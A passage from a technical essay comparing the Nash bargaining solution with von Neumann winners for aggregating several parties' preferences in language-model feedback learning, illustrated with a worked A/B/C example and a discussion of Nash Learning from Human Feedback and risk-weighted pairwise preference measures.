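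The method needs no zero, no unit, no logistic curve and no assumption about how people choose between lotteries. A party can't gain influence through large rewards, since it can't prefer an output more than 100% of the time. The method guarantees that, with high probability, no rival beats the chosen lottery by more than a margin that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But the margin grows with the number of possible outputs, and the method needs comparisons between specific pairs, so it isn't practical for free-form text without a model that generalises between outputs. In the simulation, where one of the two parties gave twice as many answers as the other, the method's loss went towards zero as the data grew, but the loss of a pooled estimate did not.

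The example with A, B and C shows what it loses. Each party values its favourite option at 1, B at b, and both its least favourite option and no deal at 0.

| | Nash solution | Von Neumann winner, if choices follow the Bradley–Terry model | Von Neumann winner, if parties always follow their rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.6 | B | B | Any output or lottery |
| b = 0.4 | Coin flip between A and C | A, C or any lottery between them | Any output or lottery |

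In the middle column the winner matches the utilitarian choice, and Zhong and colleagues prove that this always happens with one or two parties whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same unit. The rule's information about b comes from how often the parties waver, so it still has the problem of the noise scale. If the parties never waver, every pair splits evenly and any output counts as a winner, including one that gives a party nothing.

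Small differences in weight also affect the von Neumann winner more than they affect a bargaining solution. Suppose b = 0.4 and party 1 represents 51% of the population, with the weights set to match. A then beats both B and C on average, so the von Neumann winner is always A. The weighted Nash rule would choose A with probability 0.51 and C otherwise.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos and colleagues, 2024) looks for an equilibrium of a similar game between language-model policies. The "Nash" in the title refers to Nash's equilibrium, not his bargaining solution. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) object that average pairwise preferences can't distinguish a response that some people love and others hate from one that nearly everyone finds acceptable. They replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad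 results, and one version applies it across groups of raters. At the extreme, that version would score each output by its win rate in the group that likes it least. If the parties always follow their rankings, this score favours B, a sensible choice at b = 0.6. But it also favours B at b = 0.4, when both parties would prefer the coin flip, because the rankings are the same.

A designer could add the coin flip to the list of options and ask the parties to compare it with B. At b = 0.4 both parties choose the coin flip, so B can no longer be part of a von Neumann winner. At b = 0.6 both choose B, which rules out the coin flip. A remains a winner in both cases, though, because party 1 prefers it to every other option and party 2 prefers every other option to it, so A ties with each of them.
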